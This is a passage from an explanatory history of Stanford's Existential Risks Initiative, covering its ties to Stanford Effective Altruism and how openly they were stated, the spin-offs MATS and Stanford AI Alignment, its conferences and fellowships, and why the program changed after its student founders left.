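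Applicants had to argue that their project would make a permanent catastrophe less likely, which meant accepting, at least for the proposal, that this was the goal to pursue. A project aimed only at reducing the ordinary suffering caused by climate change did not qualify. Many people outside effective altruism agree that preventing extinction is worthwhile. Requiring research proposals to serve that goal is more distinctive, though a program on existential risk could hardly have used a very different test.

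Formal rules also don't account for social pressure. A student could qualify without sharing the movement's beliefs and then find that most of the organizers held them. Some may have felt like outsiders, as Jeyapragasan had at his first Stanford EA meetings. There is no good evidence of how common this was at SERI.

### Disclosure of the link

SERI's connection to effective altruism was public from the beginning. Five days after the launch, The Stanford Daily named the local effective altruism community as one of SERI's partners, identified Jeyapragasan as the club's president and explained what effective altruism was. He told the paper that many effective altruists wanted to make sure the future went well, which meant preventing extinction or the permanent downfall of civilization.

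Later descriptions were less complete. Founders Pledge described SERI to donors as a collaboration between faculty and students, but did not mention Stanford EA or effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's descriptions of its grants to SERI did not mention the club either. The summer guide for applicants linked to effective altruist sources but did not mention that club members helped run the program. Gertler described the 2022 conference as the work of "a coalition of groups" that included SERI, and did not name the others.

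A Stanford student who read the Daily in May 2020 could have known about the link. Someone who joined a conference from abroad a year later might not have, unless they had found the conference through the EA Forum. Even a clear statement of the link might have meant little to many students. Wiblin mentioned a 2022 survey suggesting that only 7.5 percent of students at New York University had heard of effective altruism, though the figure may have been higher at Stanford, where the club advertised heavily.

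## What SERI did after its student founders left

### Departures and successors

Jeyapragasan was still SERI's program director in mid-2022, but he had probably left by early 2023. He and three others founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which supports Boston-area students who want careers in AI safety. It advertised its first jobs with a December 14 deadline and no year, but the year was almost certainly 2022, because the founders planned to attend EAGxBerkeley, an effective altruism conference held that month. Jeyapragasan could have kept his Stanford post for a while, but in February 2023 Elizabeth Cooper announced SERI's third conference on the EA Forum, according to the forum's SERI entry, and he had announced the first two. Stanford EA now lists him as working on "strengthening democracy" at Civitech, a political technology company.

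SERI does not seem to have named a new program director, and it is unknown when the other early organizers left. Researchers took over much of the public role. Stanford STS's *Alumni Newsletter* (2022) welcomed two of them that autumn: Trond Undheim, a futurist and podcaster, as a research scholar, and Dan Zimmer, a political theorist, as a postdoctoral fellow. Zimmer had studied at the New School, Chicago and Cornell, so he had not come to SERI through the Stanford club. Neither man's job was to run large programs for students around the world, and apparently nobody else at SERI took on that work.

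### How MATS became independent

MATS, originally short for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars," began as a six-week trial through which SERI wanted to get more people working on the theory of AI alignment. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, mentored all the participants. In the last part of the trial, each participant explained and extended an earlier piece of research from a list Hubinger had chosen. SERI described the trial as its own, in partnership with Hubinger, though Stanford EA claimed to have incubated MATS. The club may have supplied some of the organizers.

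The known grants for MATS went through nonprofits outside Stanford. Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 for the first round and $1,008,127 for the second to BERI, the Berkeley nonprofit that had also received the stipends for SERI's summer fellows. It gave $1,240,840 for the fourth round to a different nonprofit, AI Safety Support. Even without the third round, these grants total $2.44 million, more than the $2.13 million that Open Philanthropy gave to SERI by name.

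By its fourth round, in the summer of 2023, MATS had little to do with Stanford students, and only 30 percent of participants were students at all. It chose 69 of 461 applicants for a training phase, and 60 of them went on to do research with 15 mentors, mostly in an office in Berkeley.

MATS was still advertising a job under SERI's name in late May 2023, but in its review of that summer's round, it called itself "formerly SERI MATS." In its next grants for the program, Open Philanthropy described a collaboration between BERI and AI Safety Support, without SERI, and MATS now calls itself independent. None of these sources explains the separation. Since outside nonprofits already handled the program's money, it may have required little more than a new name. Ryan Kidd, who leads MATS, had earlier done alignment research for SERI.

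### Stanford AI Alignment

Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA), a student group on AI safety, came out of Stanford EA. Its founder, Gabriel Mukobi, told the Washington Post that when he first heard AI might wipe out humanity, he cared mostly about animal welfare and found the idea hard to believe. He then joined Stanford EA, and rapid progress in AI made the warnings seem more plausible to him. He announced SAIA in the summer of 2022.

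In *The Tree of Life*, Mukobi explained that Stanford EA's organizers had decided that spring to move most of their AI activities into a separate group. Talks on AI had drawn students the organizers had never met, some of whom had heard of the introductory fellowship and chosen not to apply. Some members also complained that the club seemed to be only about AI. A separate group could recruit people put off by effective altruism, and the club could go back to comparing causes.

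Under Mukobi's plan, SAIA would invite a very wide range of students to an introductory session with free food and books, then put those interested into reading groups. The most promising would become core members and get regular individual advice, shared work sessions and help finding jobs. Those who went on to careers in the field would come back to mentor others. Mukobi estimated that an organizer working ten hours a week could support 16 people in reading groups and five core members. SAIA would judge itself mainly by how many students entered useful alignment careers because of it, though Mukobi thought that counting people alone was a bad strategy.

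Mukobi's advice on professors attracted attention because the Post quoted it. SAIA would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors," apparently meaning those who did not think alignment was worth working on. The Post left out that SAIA would still ask professors for a few minutes at the start of their classes, and that the policy would last only until the group had a better reputation. The policy was still odd for a group that hoped to join a faculty-led program. Mukobi wanted to make SAIA a "child organization" of SERI, or of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, partly to benefit from their reputations.

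The Post reported that SERI sponsored a student AI safety group, almost certainly SAIA, but did not say whether the sponsorship meant money, a room or just a faculty sponsor. There is no evidence that SAIA formally became part of SERI. By June 2023 Mukobi was warning readers that the group had "diverged significantly" from some of his plans, without saying which ones.

In September 2022 Mukobi advertised a for-credit, student-led seminar in an email that mentioned neither effective altruism nor longtermism. By the following summer, 100 students had completed SAIA's introductory or intermediate discussions. SAIA had taken over the part of Stanford EA's outreach that was closest to SERI's subject.

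### The 2023 conference

SERI's third conference, on April 20–22, 2023, was closer to an ordinary academic meeting than the first two. SERI's *Third Annual Stanford Existential Risks Conference* asked for abstracts of up to 400 words, followed by papers of 3,000 to 6,000 words. It especially encouraged younger scholars and welcomed "constructive critiques" of the field, including of longtermism.

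| | 2021 and 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Free, online | Free, at Stanford and online |
| Speakers | Advertised speakers and panels | Keynote speakers, and more than 40 others with papers |
| Admission | A three- to five-minute application | Sign-ups reviewed by organizers |
| Audience | More than 1,000 people in 2021 | About 80 in person, with much more room online |
| What it offered or produced | Talks, private career meetings and free books | Talks, private meetings and a volume of papers |

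The in-person audience was smaller mostly because of the size of the venue. Organizers gave some preference to people who had worked on several kinds of risk, but encouraged almost everyone to sign up online. They also gave attendees software for arranging private meetings, so people could still look for jobs and collaborators. SERI now also asked for research and published it, which was a bigger change than the smaller audience. *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades* (Zimmer, Undheim and Edwards 2023) collected the papers that September. SERI lists 19, plus an introduction and a conclusion.

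The main theme was how one risk can make another worse, or occasionally better. Florian Jehn of ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a global disaster, gave an example that Edwards recounted in CISAC's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*. Farmers today use too much fertilizer, and reducing the resulting nitrogen pollution helps the environment. But after a nuclear war, when artificial fertilizer might be unavailable, leftover nitrogen could help survivors grow food. In his own paper, Edwards argued that large emitters will probably reverse some of their climate policies, and that the present system is unlikely to prevent catastrophic warming.

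CISAC had also advertised discussions on the "ethics of radical longtermism." None of the published papers mentions longtermism in its title, so it is hard to tell what came of these discussions. Émile Torres is one of longtermism's best-known critics, but gave a paper on people who have wanted to kill on a vast scale, such as the leader of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

When CISAC interviewed SERI's scholars about the conference, Zimmer said that efforts to save humanity can easily become excuses for excluding or killing some people, and that the hard choices should not be left to "a small, homogenous group of self-appointed specialists." He did not mention effective altruists, but he traced concern about extinction from AI to transhumanists and futurists of the 1990s and noted criticism of the field's narrow philosophical basis. SERI had tried to bring in people from more disciplines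 and institutions than such meetings usually attract, but it did not exclude the old circle. Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had helped run SERI's 2021 summer program, co-wrote one of the papers.

### Scholars and teaching

SERI's postdoctoral fellows each worked under a faculty member on advanced AI, biological risks, nuclear risks or extreme climate change. They also taught an existing course or one of their own, and Stanford STS hosted them. The fellowship was close to the post Founders Pledge had asked donors to fund.

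A later fellow, Max Lamparth, held a joint post at SERI, CISAC and the Stanford Center for AI Safety, according to Stanford Brainstorm's *People*. In 2024 and 2025, Luby Lab listed work by all three scholars, including Undheim's scenarios for the year 2075, Zimmer's article on Michel Foucault and human extinction, and an article by Lamparth and Jacquelyn Schneider on why the military cannot trust AI. Lamparth also connected SERI to SAIA's founder, Mukobi, who lists a paper with him, Schneider and three others. This appears to be the study of how language models might escalate military conflicts that Luby Lab also lists.

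Edwards preferred a faculty-led approach. He told the Post in 2023 that a new postdoc would teach an AI alignment class in the computer science department. Unlike SAIA's student-led seminar, it would be "a regular Stanford class." The Post did not say whether the postdoc belonged to SERI.

### SERI in 2025 and 2026

SERI published *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference* and then changed to one-day symposia. The 2025 symposium, on April 4, was free and streamed live, and the first 180 people to register could attend in person, according to the EA Forum notice *Register for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium*. This admission rule was simpler than those for SERI's first three conferences.

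SERI devoted the 2026 symposium to emerging technologies. The program included Stuart Russell and Rose Gottemoeller, who had both spoken at the first conference, and Colin Kahl, CISAC's former co-director, who had returned to Stanford from the Defense Department. Most of the others on the program came from Stanford, Berkeley, the RAND research institute and biosecurity organizations. The lunch break included a poster session and tables for clubs, which SERI did not name.

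The summer fellowship had become a Stanford program again. SERI's *SERI Summer Fellowship* limited the 2025 round to Stanford students, although the 2021 and 2022 rounds had been open to outsiders. For 2026, CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship* advertised $8,000 for ten weeks, only $500 more than in 2020. Fellows would work on campus with a mentor, attend weekly seminars and present a poster. The page listed 164 active applications, so the program did not need the effective altruist network to find applicants. CISAC also defined existential risks more loosely than the 2021 guide had, as risks that "could cause the collapse of human civilization," whether or not the collapse was permanent.

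Luby and Edwards are still co-directors, according to the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People*. SERI's current staff and funding are much less clear. The $1.5 million grant of January 2021 was for two years, so it should have run out around the start of 2023. Open Philanthropy described its later $630,000 gift in the same words as its 2023 grant for MATS, so the gift may date from about then. As of July 2025, Open Philanthropy listed no other grants to SERI by name. Stanford may now pay for some of the work, or SERI may have other donors.

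### Stanford EA in 2026

Stanford EA still does much of what it did in Jeyapragasan's time. It runs Arete, a seven-week introduction to effective altruism, and a career accelerator, in which members work on their plans together. A second reading group, Gravitas, covers dangerous technologies and global challenges, with a weekly dinner. Gravitas may partly replace the reading groups on existential risk that the club and SERI once shared. The club also plans a project incubator.

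The two organizations do not seem to have any formal tie now. On its EA Forum page, *Stanford Effective Altruism*, Stanford EA says it sometimes works with SAIA on AI safety events but does not mention SERI. Informal contact is likely, since Stanford EA may have had a table at the 2026 symposium and its members can apply for the summer fellowship. Effective altruists also still hear about SERI's events through forum posts such as *2026 Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium*.

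### Possible causes

A program that depends on a few students is likely to change when they graduate. Graduation would have removed many of the volunteers who worked with Jeyapragasan, though it does not explain his own departure, because he had already finished his degree when he ran SERI full time. Stanford EA has the same problem, and in 2026 it was looking for new board members because earlier leaders had left for career opportunities.

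The best-documented reason for part of the change is that AI safety grew into a separate student cause. Mukobi said that Stanford EA created SAIA to reach students who did not want to join an effective altruism group. AI safety groups also appeared on about 20 American and European campuses in the year and a half before the Post's report, and Jeyapragasan went to work with two of them, at Harvard and MIT. The growth of these groups explains why student work on AI moved out of Stanford EA, but not why SERI stopped running summer research for people outside Stanford.

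Money is a plausible explanation for that. The $630,000 gift was less than half the size of the previous grant, and a program for Stanford students is cheaper and easier to run than a worldwide one. But neither SERI nor its funder seems to have said that a lack of money forced any program to close or shrink.

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 badly damaged effective altruism's reputation. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors and had been an advertised speaker at SERI's conference that February. SERI therefore had a reason to distance itself from the movement, but much of the change had started earlier. Stanford EA decided to create SAIA in the spring of 2022, SERI was recruiting postdocs by the middle of that year, and Zimmer and Undheim had arrived by autumn. The scandal may have made SERI more eager to invite critics in 2023, though Zimmer said the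 reason was that the field had become too narrow.
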